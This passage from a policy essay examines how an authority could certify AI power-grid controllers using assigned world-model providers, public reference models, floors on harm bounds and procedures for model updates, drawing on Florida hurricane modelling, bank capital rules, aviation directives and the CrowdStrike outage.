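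The incentive is weaker for rare disasters. Suppose an insurer covers up to €500 million of blackout damage and believes the yearly risk is 0.0004 when it is really 0.002. Ignoring its costs and profit, it charges €200,000 a year for cover that should cost €1 million. But the chance of no blackout in the first ten years is 98 percent, and by then the managers who set the price may have left. The insurer also has no financial reason to worry about damage above €500 million. Insurance would therefore be a useful addition to an authority's own checks, but a poor substitute for them.

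*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026) is the proposal closest to the Gujarat trial. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, funded by fees that companies opt to pay. A developer would neither choose its auditor nor pay it directly. The weakness is that participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out unless customers or regulators insist on an audit.

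The plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill for licensed verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | In Congress, not law |
| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer, from up to five approved verifiers | Typically the developer | Enacted |
| Single industry body | Developer | Developer pays the auditor; industry funds the body | Proposal |
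| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Signed; auditors due by 31 December |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer assesses the risk itself | Developer, through premiums | Proposal |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Companies, through opt-in fees | Proposal |

### Who should assign the provider

For world models, the evidence favours having the authority assign providers. In the grid example, the authority could draw two at random from the accepted providers whose models cover the region, leaving out pairs that failed its test for shared errors. A random draw also protects against favouritism by the authority's staff, if outsiders can check how the draw works.

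Under pure random assignment, a provider that improves its model gets no more work than one that does not. To reward improvement, the authority can increase a provider's chance of selection if its model does well on hidden test cases that include both planted defects and everyday forecasts.

### Who should pay, and how much

Developers can cover the cost of assessment without paying the provider directly. The authority would charge every applicant the same fee, whether its controller passes or fails, and pay providers a fixed amount for each assessment.

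Suppose there are 20 applications a year and four providers, each of which spends €2 million a year maintaining its model. If two providers are drawn at random for each application, each provider would average ten assignments a year, so €200,000 per assignment would cover its costs, and each applicant would pay €400,000. But in about one year in 17, a given provider would get six assignments or fewer and earn at most €1.2 million. It might then cut its staff or leave the market. Paying providers part of the money as a yearly retainer would prevent this.

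A provider can still depend on developers if it sells them other services. A provider that earns €1 million a year advising a developer on controller design, for example, has a reason to keep that developer happy when the authority assigns it the developer's controller. The authority could forbid such work or, less strictly, exclude the provider from that developer's cases for several years.

### Re-checking the results

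The authority can re-check a provider's calculation even though it cannot measure the blackout risk. A different team would run the same controller in the frozen world model and see whether they get the same harm bound. They would also look for unexplained changes to settings, such as a lower failure rate for one developer's equipment.

If the authority re-checks a random fifth of assessments, as in Gujarat, a provider that reports one result too favourably has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a re-check. If it does this five times, the chance that at least one of those results is re-checked is 67 percent, and with ten it is 89 percent. Random checks are therefore better at discouraging habitual leniency than at catching a single favour. The authority should also re-check every result just under the limit, because false reports in Gujarat clustered there.

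### Disclosing failed attempts

Other regulators already require some disclosure when companies change assessors. An American public company that replaces its financial auditor must tell investors within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with the auditor. The former auditor then states whether it agrees with that account. In 2008, the three large rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for preliminary reviews of mortgage securities even if the issuer then chose another agency, and to disclose which securities issuers had submitted for review.

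An authority that already requires providers to report every run could also require them to report informal enquiries. Developers might then stop looking for flaws early, because every bad result would go on record. Practice runs are useful, and a developer who finds and fixes a fault should not be penalised for it. The authority can keep these results confidential and treat an early failure as a reason to examine the correction, without counting it against the final controller.

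Disclosure is necessary even when the authority assigns the providers. Suppose two of four accepted providers would pass an unsafe controller, and the authority draws two at random for each application. The chance of drawing both lenient providers is one in six. A developer who can withdraw after an unfavourable result and reapply for a new draw has a 67 percent chance of drawing both within six attempts. To prevent this, the authority can send a revised controller back to the providers that assessed the original and add a new provider only as an extra check.

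## Keeping a public model beside private ones

Random assignment stops a developer from picking a lenient provider, but it does not help if all the providers are lenient. An authority that owns no model would have little to compare the providers' models with. Under the arrangement called reference plus challengers, the authority would run a public world model alongside the accepted private models for every controller. Florida has used something close to this in hurricane insurance for almost two decades. Banking regulators do something similar when they compare each bank's own models with a common formula.

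### Florida's commission

A hurricane model simulates many thousands of years of storms and estimates what they would cost insurers. Florida's insurers use the results to justify their premiums, which by law must be neither excessive nor inadequate. Several insurers failed after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and experts disagreed about how to project losses. In 1995 the state created a commission to decide which models insurers may use. Florida Statutes' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* lists the commission's 12 members, who include a consumer advocate, several actuaries, a meteorologist, a statistician and a structural engineer.

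The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology revises and publishes its standards every odd-numbered year, most recently in *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025). The six groups of standards cover general matters, meteorology, statistics, damage to buildings, insurance calculations and software. A modelling company must show, for example, how well its model reproduces the losses from past hurricanes and how much the output changes when the inputs change. The 2025 standards also cover the use of AI.

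A professional team then visits the company. In late 2025 it had 11 members, with at least two each from meteorology, statistics, engineering, actuarial science and computing. Companies had refused to reveal trade secrets at public meetings because their competitors were in the audience, so the team inspects these on the company's premises and the commission discusses them in closed sessions. The commission votes in public and posts the final documentation for accepted models on its website. A company whose model fails can appeal.

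In 2007, the standards kept out a model from Risk Management Solutions (RMS, now part of Moody's) that forecast losses over only the next five years. The professional team found that it did not meet several standards, and RMS withdrew it instead of arguing its case before the commission (Claims Journal, 2007).

In August 2026, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Models Currently Determined Acceptable under the 2023 Hurricane Standards* listed six organisations with accepted hurricane models. Five are companies: Verisk, Moody's, Cotality, Karen Clark & Company and Impact Forecasting. The sixth is Florida International University, which runs the public model.

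### How far accepted models differ

Experts told Insurance Journal that the losses projected by accepted models often differed by as much as 50 percent. *A Comparison of Hurricane Loss Models* (Cole, Macpherson and McCullough, 2010) found that the major models use the same factors but treat them differently, which can make their estimates of expected yearly loss vary considerably.

The most detailed comparison is *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (2026), by Erik Heitfield, an economist at the Federal Reserve. It collects the losses that seven accepted models projected for each ZIP code. The models broadly agreed on which places were riskiest but not on how risky they were. In the riskiest quarter of ZIP codes, the lowest projections were about the same as the average projection for the next quarter down.

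Most of this disagreement comes from differences in judgement, so more data would not remove it. All seven models already use the same federal record of storms since the 1850s and similar property data. Some companies give less weight to old storms because they think the climate has changed since. Companies also use different engineering models to estimate the wind at each house, and different mixtures of claims records, engineering studies and expert opinion to estimate the damage. The public model is therefore useful for checking the private companies' judgement, but it is a poor check on gaps in the storm record because all the models share them.

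It is unclear whether the differences have narrowed. Heitfield gives figures for 2019 and 2021, and updates between those years substantially changed the spread in some places, but two years are too few to show a trend. Modellers must file their projected losses by ZIP code with every submission, so somebody could assemble a longer series.

### Acceptance and accuracy

Florida law requires the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to judge whether models are "accurate or reliable" but defines neither word. The commission considers a model accurate if it meets the commission's standards, and reliable if repeated runs give statistically similar results without known bias. A model could satisfy both definitions and still greatly overestimate or underestimate the yearly loss. The accepted models give different figures for the same houses, so some of them must be wrong.

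Acceptance means that qualified people have examined the data, methods and software and found that they meet a published standard. That is useful to an insurer, but it cannot settle what a policy should cost. *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017) questions the assumption that science can supply one true measure of risk, and observes that arguments about the price of insurance have become technical disputes over estimates.

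Those disputes take years of actual losses to settle. Short-term models from RMS and two competitors, AIR and EQECAT, all forecast above-average losses for the years after 2005. Karen Clark & Company calculated that the forecasts implied between $48.8 billion and $54.6 billion of insured hurricane losses from 2006 to 2009 (PropertyCasualty360, 2010). Actual losses were $13.3 billion. The firm now sells a competing model, but its comparison is simple arithmetic.

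The long-term average would have implied $40 billion over the same four years, so the quiet seasons made the conventional forecast look bad too. They are therefore weak evidence that Florida was right to be strict with RMS. The episode is better evidence about competition, because three rival companies had all raised their forecasts, and an insurer that bought all three models would have found them in close agreement.

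### The public model and the choice of provider

Florida's insurance regulator uses the university's model to check insurers' requests for higher premiums. Florida Statutes' *Public hurricane loss projection model; reporting of data by insurers* requires insurers to hand over their loss data on request so that the university can keep the model up to date. Insurers may also use the model for a fee that covers its running costs. The model must pass the same review as the private models, and it has met every set of standards from 2006 on.

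The regulator did not wait for that review, however. In 2007 Marco Rubio, then speaker of the Florida House, asked the commission to compare the public model with four accepted private ones. The commission had not yet evaluated the public model when he asked, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's Report To Speaker Rubio* (2007). A grid authority would do better to have its public model validated before any comparison, because private providers could otherwise dismiss unfavourable results.

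Heitfield uses a simple mathematical model to show what a regulator gains from having its own loss model. The regulator caps the premium at a fixed percentage above the expected loss, which it can take from its own model or from whichever accepted model the insurer submits. Suppose three accepted models put the yearly loss on a house at $1,000, $1,200 and $1,500, and the cap is 20 percent above the loss. An insurer free to choose will submit the third model and can charge up to $1,800. If the regulator uses its own figure of $1,200, the cap is $1,440 whatever the insurer submits. A new private model that put the loss at $2,000 would raise the cap to $2,400 if the insurer chooses the model, but would not change the cap based on the regulator's figure.

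Florida's insurers want a high estimate and a grid developer wants a low one, but the remedy in both cases is for the authority to base its decision on its own model. A developer then gains nothing by finding a lenient provider.

Heitfield also found that premiums were higher where the accepted models disagreed more. He estimates that if the spread had been a tenth smaller in 2021, a typical homeowner would have paid $50 to $90 less that year. This could be because insurers choose the most favourable model or because they charge extra when they do not know which model to believe, and he cannot tell which from his data. He thinks that in practice the regulator probably relies partly on the public model and partly on what insurers submit.

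Insurance Journal reports that insurers have been able to average two or more accepted models since 2023. Averaging reduces the effect of a single extreme model. But if an insurer may choose which models to average, it can still pick the two highest, which in the example would give an average of $1,350 and a cap of $1,620.

### Six models on the same houses

The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which reimburses insurers for part of their losses after a large hurricane, uses all the accepted models to set what it charges them, rather than letting anyone choose one. The fund's *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) describes how modellers ran all six on the same $3.8 trillion of insured property. The fund's actuaries ranked the results from lowest to highest and gave them weights of 5, 15, 30, 30, 15 and 5 percent, so an unusually high or low result has little influence, whichever company's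 model produced it.

This is sensible for setting a price, where an error in either direction costs somebody money, but it would be dangerous for certification. Suppose six models gave a grid controller harm bounds of 0.0003, 0.0004, 0.0005, 0.0007, 0.0009 and 0.006. The combined bound is 0.00087 with the fund's weights, so the controller passes, but 0.00147 with equal weights, so it fails. The fund's weights would suppress the one model that might have accounted for the relay software.

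*SB 1448* (2026), a Florida Senate bill, would require the fund to average the results of all accepted models. The fund keeps the individual results confidential at the modellers' request, so outsiders cannot see which model was the outlier. It also leaves the public model out of its more detailed calculations by territory and building type, for which it averages four private models. An authority that wants to use its public model as a check needs to build the model in enough detail for every decision the authority has to make.

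### California without a public model

California was the last American state to let insurers base their rates on forward-looking catastrophe models, according to LAist. On 1 August 2025 the state announced that it had completed its review of three wildfire models, from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company. The California Department of Insurance's *Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians who need it most* (2025) describes a six-month process open to public participation.

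However, participants had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Torres notes in *Department of Insurance Allows Insurers to Base Rates on Wildfire Models* that the state had not released the models or their methods when it accepted them. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected to the secrecy and to links between the modellers' shareholders and the insurance industry.

Some secrecy may be necessary to get companies to take part. But Florida's commission has accepted hurricane models from the same three companies, and it publishes their documentation and withholds only trade secrets. Heitfield could compare seven Florida models without anyone's permission. Nobody outside the review could do the same for California's three wildfire models, and the state has no model of its own to run beside them.

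SB 429, a California law passed in autumn 2025, provides for a university consortium to develop a public wildfire model with a start-up grant from the state. In December 2025 the California Department of Insurance (2025) expected to invite expressions of interest the following month, but the invitation went out on 25 March 2026, with answers due by 22 June. *The California Public Wildfire Model*, from the department, gave October 2026 as the expected date for the first grant.

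A bill analysis for the California Legislature called the funding and timetable "vague at best". It also quoted the department as saying that Florida's model took five years and millions of dollars to establish. At that pace, California's model would be ready around 2031, six years after insurers began using the private ones.

### Bank capital and the output floor

Bank regulators limit private models with a formula instead of a second model. A bank must finance part of its business with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. The minimum depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which safer loans count for less. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 35 percent counts as €35. Banks can use standardised weights set by regulators or, with permission, calculate the risk with their own models. Lower risk figures reduce the capital a bank needs, so banks, like grid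 developers, have an interest in lenient models.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, measured the differences between banks' models in 2013. For one hypothetical diversified trading portfolio, 15 banks calculated capital requirements ranging from about €13 million to €34 million. In another exercise, 32 banks assessed loans to the same borrowers. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were, much like Florida's modellers with ZIP codes. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 percent, the choice of model could move the reported ratio by up to two percentage points either way, although for most banks the effect was under one point.

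In 2017 the committee agreed on an output floor. Once it is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of the total under the standardised method. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standardised method and €58 billion under its own models would have to use €72.5 billion. At a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, it would need €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.64 billion.

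Countries are introducing the floor at different speeds.

| | Position in 2026 | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Floor of 55% | Rises each year to 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary relief after that |
| United Kingdom | New rules not yet in force | 60% from January 2027, 72.5% from 2030 |
| United States | The largest banks must meet the requirements under both methods | Regulators proposed a revised system in March 2026 |

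The EU's floor would not affect the bank in the example in 2026, because its €58 billion is above 55 percent of the standardised figure. The existing American rule is stricter than the Basel floor. A large bank must satisfy both the standardised calculation and the one based on its own credit models, so its models can raise its requirement but cannot lower it below the standardised one.

The floor is easy to apply and hard to evade, but it is crude. It covers the bank's total, so a very lenient mortgage model can go uncorrected if the bank's other models are strict. Once the floor determines a bank's requirement, improving the bank's own models no longer changes how much capital it needs. The standardised weights can also be wrong, and if they understate the risk of one kind of loan, the floor for that loan will be too low.

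### A floor for harm bounds

A grid authority could adopt the same rule and raise any private harm bound that falls below a fixed share of the public model's bound to that share. The share would have to be much smaller than 72.5 percent. With a limit of 0.001, a 72.5 percent floor would fail every controller whose public bound exceeded about 0.00138, whatever the private models found. Honest estimates of rare events can easily differ by a factor of three, so the public model would decide nearly every close case, and the authority would in effect rely on a single model while still paying for private ones.

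With a floor of one quarter, a controller would fail automatically only if its public bound was above 0.004. Suppose the public bound is 0.002 and a private provider reports 0.0004. The floor raises the private figure to 0.0005, still under the limit. But the controller passes under the private model and fails under the public one, so the authority should investigate before it decides. The floor then guards against extremely lenient models, and investigators handle ordinary disagreements.

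A floor set by the public model gives no protection when that model is the more lenient one, for example if it omits the relay fault and gives a bound of 0.0003 while a private model gives 0.003. A high bound from a private provider must therefore also be able to start an investigation, which is why these providers are called challengers.

### What the authority gains from running its own model

If the authority runs the public model on every controller, it can record how each provider's bounds usually compare with the public model's. Suppose a provider's bounds normally lie between half and twice the public figure, but its bound for one developer's controller is a tenth of that figure. The authority can then ask why. The developer may have tuned the controller to that provider's model, or the controller may have a safety feature that the public model does not represent. Without a common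 reference, the authority could see such a pattern only if two private providers had assessed the same controllers.

The staff who maintain a model also learn which judgements are difficult. Someone who has had to estimate how often relay software fails, and has seen how much the harm bound depends on that estimate, will ask a private provider better questions than someone who has only read the documentation. Florida's law adds to this expertise by giving the public modellers access to insurers' loss data. The grid authority could likewise require network operators to supply their outage and relay records.

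The main weakness of a public model is that developers can tune their controllers to it. Private models also help with this, because developers cannot study them as closely. A controller that does well in the public model and badly in both private ones may have exploited a gap in the public one.

### Money, age and imitation

A public model needs money every year. Florida's standards change every two years, and the university that manages the state's public model has to update it and go through the review again each time. If funding lapsed, the model would become outdated, and private providers could reasonably blame any disagreement with their own models on its age. Who manages the model can also become a political question. A 2025 bill would have moved management of Florida's model to another university, but lawmakers dropped it that May, according to Insurance Journal.

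Qualified people are also scarce. In November 2025, five of the Florida commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The professional team still covered these subjects, but there were fewer specialists among the commission members who vote on its findings.

Florida offers little evidence that a subsidised model drives out private ones. Karen Clark & Company first won acceptance under the 2017 standards and Impact Forecasting under the 2019 standards, both long after the public model did. But hurricane modellers can sell to insurers and reinsurers in many other places, while a provider of grid models might have no customer except the authority.

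Imitation is the hardest problem to detect. If a provider faces awkward questions whenever its model departs far from the public one, it can avoid them by moving its model closer. The authority would then see more agreement and might mistake it for accuracy. Imitation does not seem to have gone very far in Florida, where Heitfield's figures show that the models still differed widely in 2021, some 14 years after the public model's first review. But Florida's regulator does not reject a private model for disagreeing with the public one, and a fixed floor for harm bounds would give providers a stronger reason to imitate it. A provider that knew the public bound could report a figure slightly above the floor.

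The authority can reduce that temptation by running the public model on each new controller only after the private providers have filed their results. A provider could still run a published model itself, so the authority should also reward providers, for example with more assignments, when an investigation finds that they were right and the public model was wrong. The authority would also correct the public model in those cases.

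## Changing or withdrawing a model already in use

When a provider releases a better world model, or someone finds a serious error in the old one, the authority has to decide what happens to every controller certified under the old version, because correcting the model does not correct those certificates. An error in the model does not make all these controllers dangerous, but none of them has a valid harm bound until someone reassesses it. The number of providers largely determines how many controllers need reassessment at the same time.

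### How many certificates fail together

Suppose the authority has issued 200 certificates, and each world model has a 2 percent chance per year of proving seriously wrong. If all 200 rely on one model, the expected number affected is 0.02 × 200, or 4 a year, but the actual number is zero in 98 percent of years and 200 in the rest.

Suppose instead that four independent models support 50 certificates each, and that each model has a 2 percent chance of proving wrong in a given year. The expected number of certificates affected per year is still 4 (4 × 0.02 × 50). The chance that all four models prove wrong in the same year is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million. But at least one would prove wrong in 7.8 percent of years (1 − 0.98⁴), so the authority would have to deal with a faulty model about once every 13 years instead of once every 50 years, usually with 50 certificates affected.

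Shared errors change these figures considerably. In the last two columns of the table, part of each model's 2 percent risk comes from a cause common to all four models, such as an outage archive with no records of relay software faults.

| Yearly figures | One model | Four independent models | Four models, a tenth of the risk shared | Four models, half of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected certificates affected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
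| Chance that some are affected | 2% | 7.8% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Chance that at least 100 are affected | 2% | 0.23% | 0.39% | 1.1% |
| Chance that all 200 are affected | 2% | 0.000016% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

If four providers' models share even a tenth of their risk, a total failure is about 12,500 times as likely as it would be if the models were independent. If they share half, using four providers instead of one only halves the chance of a total failure.

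Four small failures and one large one affect the same number of certificates, so the choice between one model and four depends on how the damage grows with the size of a failure. Suppose the country has enough trained dispatchers to take over 60 grids. If every grid relies on one model and it fails, 140 grids have no one to run them. With a 2% chance of failure each year, an average of 2.8 grids a year (0.02 × 140) would be left without cover. With four independent models, the average falls to about 0.1, because the dispatchers can cope unless two models fail in the same year. If the four models share half of their failure risk, the average rises to 1.4.

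Society should prefer fewer but larger failures when most of the cost of a failure is the same however many certificates rely on the faulty model. If every faulty model leads to a €10 million inquiry, inquiries cost an average of €200,000 a year with one model and €800,000 with four. If a single blackout would lead lawmakers to ban AI controllers everywhere, only the chance of any failure matters, and one model does better. A single model can also reveal its errors sooner. If each grid has a near miss that exposes a model error once a century, 200 grids sharing a model produce one every six months, while 50 produce one every two years. For power grids, the shortage of dispatchers seems more important, since neighbouring grids also rely on each other for emergency power.

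Under an assigned panel, where each certificate relies on two of the four models, an error in one still leaves a bound from the other. The expected number of certificates left with no sound model falls from 4 a year to 0.08 if errors are independent, and to about 2 if half of the risk is shared.

### Expiry dates and routine updates

Florida limits how long an error can go unexamined by giving every accepted hurricane model an expiry date. According to the list kept by the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, all current acceptances for hurricane models end on 1 November 2027, and those for flood models end a year later. To stay on the list, a company must then pass a new review, even if nobody has found a fault in its model.

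Acceptance applies to an exact version of the model running on an exact version of the software. Companies update this software far more often than they update the model's science. Moody's obtained acceptance for the same build of its hurricane model on newer software 12 times between late June 2025 and mid-August 2026. A full review each time would be impractical, so the commission asks only whether the updated software is "functionally equivalent" to the version it already accepted.

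Moody's sends an explanation and a completed certification form, and the commission's acting chair reviews them with two members of the professional team (Martin, 2025). The decisions up to May 2026 took between 5 and 21 days, and none extended the expiry date (Martin, 2025). For an update in July 2021, the chair cited regression tests, which run the old and new versions on the same cases, and found no significant differences (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2023).

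Small changes can add up. If each of 12 updates raised a harm bound by 1 percent, the total increase would be almost 13 percent, even though nobody might call any single change significant. Since January 2026, Martin's letters have compared each release with both the previous release and another software platform from the original acceptance. The second comparison is worth copying because it would reveal gradual drift.

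A provider's summary of a substantive change can mislead too. Guy Carpenter (2024), a reinsurance broker, examined a new version of the Moody's model and found that losses on insurers' own portfolios tended to rise more than the average increase Moody's had announced. Moody's had also updated its data on the whole market to include more new and better-built houses, which held the average down, but the age of the buildings most insurers covered had not changed. A grid provider might likewise announce that its update raises harm bounds by 10 percent on average, even though the bounds for grids with old relays double. The authority therefore needs to assess each controller under the new version.

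### Airworthiness directives

Aviation has a procedure for faults found after certification. Under the American rules in eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on use. An operator breaks the law with every flight that does not comply. Anyone may propose a different remedy that is acceptably safe, and the FAA can permit a flight to a repair base.

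A recent aviation case involved an error introduced by an update. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 briefly pitched down without a command. EASA attributes the problem to a software update that made one of the flight-control computers susceptible to a fault. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data, and about 6,000 aircraft needed changes.

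On 28 November, EASA ordered airlines to put the previous version back before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that the software change took a few hours at most, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. Aircraft without the fault kept flying. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) states that the US directive covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need work, at an estimated three hours each. The FAA skipped public comment beforehand because of the danger. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July after a two-week consultation, and accepts other suitable computers besides the previous version.

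Good records made this quick response possible, because airlines could tell which aircraft had the faulty version. A grid authority could use its certificates in the same way. But returning to an earlier version helps only if the update introduced the error. If a grid model has never included the relay software fault, every earlier version has the same gap. Regulators also can't shut down a grid the way they grounded the 737 MAX, because the grid has to keep running.

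### An update that crashed 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. About 8.5 million of them crashed, according to Cybersecurity Dive, including machines at major companies and government agencies. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. About 99 percent of the company's Windows installations were back online after ten days.

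According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the error arose because one part of the software expected 21 pieces of information and another supplied only 20. The company's tests and its first few updates accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program never had to read that value. The July update required a specific value there, and the program tried to read past the end of its data. A checking tool approved the update because it was also built to expect 21 pieces. A validator who relies on a provider's own description of its model could repeat the provider's error in the same way.

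Customers could partly protect themselves against bad updates by keeping their main software one or two versions behind the latest. But according to CrowdStrike (2024), the faulty file came through a separate stream of rapid updates, which this setting did not cover. Each new release of the main software had also passed Microsoft's certification tests, but those tests used the rapid-update files current at the time, so later files could change how the certified software behaved. A grid certificate has the same weakness if it names a version of the model's code but lets the provider replace the table of relay failure rates.

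CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing updates in stages. It first sends an update to a small group of machines, then to larger and larger groups, pausing after each to collect data. It can reverse the update if something goes wrong, and customers can choose when and where to install it. If the first group had contained 1 percent of the machines that crashed, and the company had stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

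Releasing updates in stages gives a system with one supplier some of the protection of having several, but only against faults that appear during the pauses between stages. The crashes appeared almost at once, but a world model that omits a rare hazard would look fine for years. Suppose an update wrongly approves controllers that each have a 0.3 percent yearly risk of a blackout, and the authority tries it on ten grids for three months. The chance of a blackout during the trial is about 0.75 percent.

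### Controllers that act alike

Systems certified on one model may also fail together because they respond to a crisis in the same way. Jón Daníelsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has warned of this in finance for 25 years. In *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001), he argues that most financial institutions in mid-1998 used similar risk models, and that regulation often gave them similar limits. When Russia's crisis hit that summer, the volatility of some assets jumped from 16 to 40. For an unchanged portfolio, that multiplies value at risk by 2.5, so a bank already at its limit would have to sell 60 percent of its position. Many institutions sold the same kinds of assets at once, which pushed prices down further and made buyers harder to find.

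Danielsson argues that prices change when everyone acts on the same forecast, but the models treated market risk like the weather, which forecasts don't affect. He sees the crash of 1987 as an earlier example, since many investors followed a strategy of selling automatically as prices fell.

Philippe Jorion, a finance professor at the University of California, Irvine, disputed this in his 2002 paper *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems*. He points out that the vicious circle requires banks to hold similar positions, since otherwise they could trade with each other with little effect on prices. Banks also held far more capital than the rules required, and the requirement rose slowly because it was based mainly on a 60-day average of value at risk. Even if value at risk jumped 2.5-fold overnight, the average would be only a quarter higher after ten trading days. He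 also cites a comparison of national markets in the 1987 crash, in which the five that used the automatic strategy fell less, on average, than the 18 that did not.

*Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (Jorion, 2007) tested the argument on 11 large American banks. Changes in the banks' market risk charges had an average correlation of −0.033, and their trading revenues had one of 0.163. Their combined risk charge rose by only 4.5 percent in the third quarter of 1998.

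Jorion makes a strong case that capital requirements did not force the sales of 1998, but his data are less reassuring about crises in general. They are quarterly, and he acknowledges that the period was too short to study correlations in extreme conditions, which are the ones that matter here. The two banks with the largest trading operations, which held more than two-thirds of the group's trading assets, had a correlation of 0.709.

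*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) extends the argument to AI with a mathematical model. Investors choose whether to run or stay, and a crisis follows if the share that runs exceeds what the financial system can withstand. AI systems built on similar data and designs give more weight to information they all have, so they can all choose to run at once without communicating, even if banks did not hold identical portfolios beforehand. Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises that once unfolded over days or weeks to take minutes or hours. These predictions are theoretical.

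Grid controllers could produce a similar rush for spare power. Suppose ten neighbouring controllers passed certification under a world model in which each grid can always import 500 megawatts in a heatwave. Each plan is safe on its own, but if one heatwave covers the whole region, the ten controllers will together request 5,000 megawatts when perhaps 2,000 are available. Several world models would help only if they led developers to plan differently. The authority should therefore also simulate neighbouring controllers together, which would reveal the shortage even with a single model.

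### A procedure for updates and errors

The authority should start by tying each certificate to a complete version of the world model, including its code, data and settings. Providers can then release improvements at any time without altering existing certificates. The authority keeps a working copy of every version until the last certificate based on it expires. With four providers, yearly updates and certificates that last four years, it could have about 16 versions to maintain. Staggered expiry dates would spread the renewals evenly, at 50 a year for 200 certificates.

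When a provider submits an update, the authority runs the old and new versions of the model on the same cases. If the provider has changed only the software, the results should match those of the version that the authority originally validated. If the provider has changed the science, the authority reassesses every controller certified under the old version. These checks are calculations, so the authority can finish them all before the new version takes effect anywhere. If developers then modify their controllers, a few grids should adopt the changes first, because a modified controller can cause trouble on a real grid. Neighbouring grids should not adopt the changes at the same time.

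If a controller fails under the new version, or someone finds a serious error in the old one, the authority runs the controller in a second provider's model. It must first check that this model includes the hazard in question, since a pass would otherwise mean little. This step is much faster with several providers. Suppose 200 controllers are split evenly among four providers, each of which can re-run ten a month. If one provider's model fails, the other three can re-run its 50 controllers in under two months. If all 200 relied on one model and only one other provider could re-run them, the work would take 20 months.

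Meanwhile, the controllers have to keep running or hand over to people. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, warns that once financial institutions depend on AI, shutting it down might cause more disruption than leaving it on. Suppose the corrected model gives a controller a blackout risk of 0.003 a year, three times the limit, and the developer needs 30 days to fix it. The risk over those 30 days is 0.003 × 30/365, or about 0.00025. If an overnight handover to dispatchers who are out of practice has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a blackout, shutting the controller down is about four times as likely to cause one as waiting for the fix. With 200 such grids and independent risks, the chance of at least one blackout is about 18 percent if all hand over at once and 5 percent if all wait. Immediate shutdown is safer only if the corrected risk is above roughly 0.012 a year.

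Temporary limits can reduce the risk of waiting. If the relay software has a fault, the authority could suspend remote updates to the relays, require more reserve power and have a dispatcher approve the controller's decisions during storms. It can apply these measures only to grids that use the affected relays, as the A320 directive applied only to aircraft with the affected computer. The order should set a date by which the controller must pass again under a corrected model. Until then, dispatchers can practise running the grid without the controller, so that the authority can withdraw the certificate on that date if the controller still fails.
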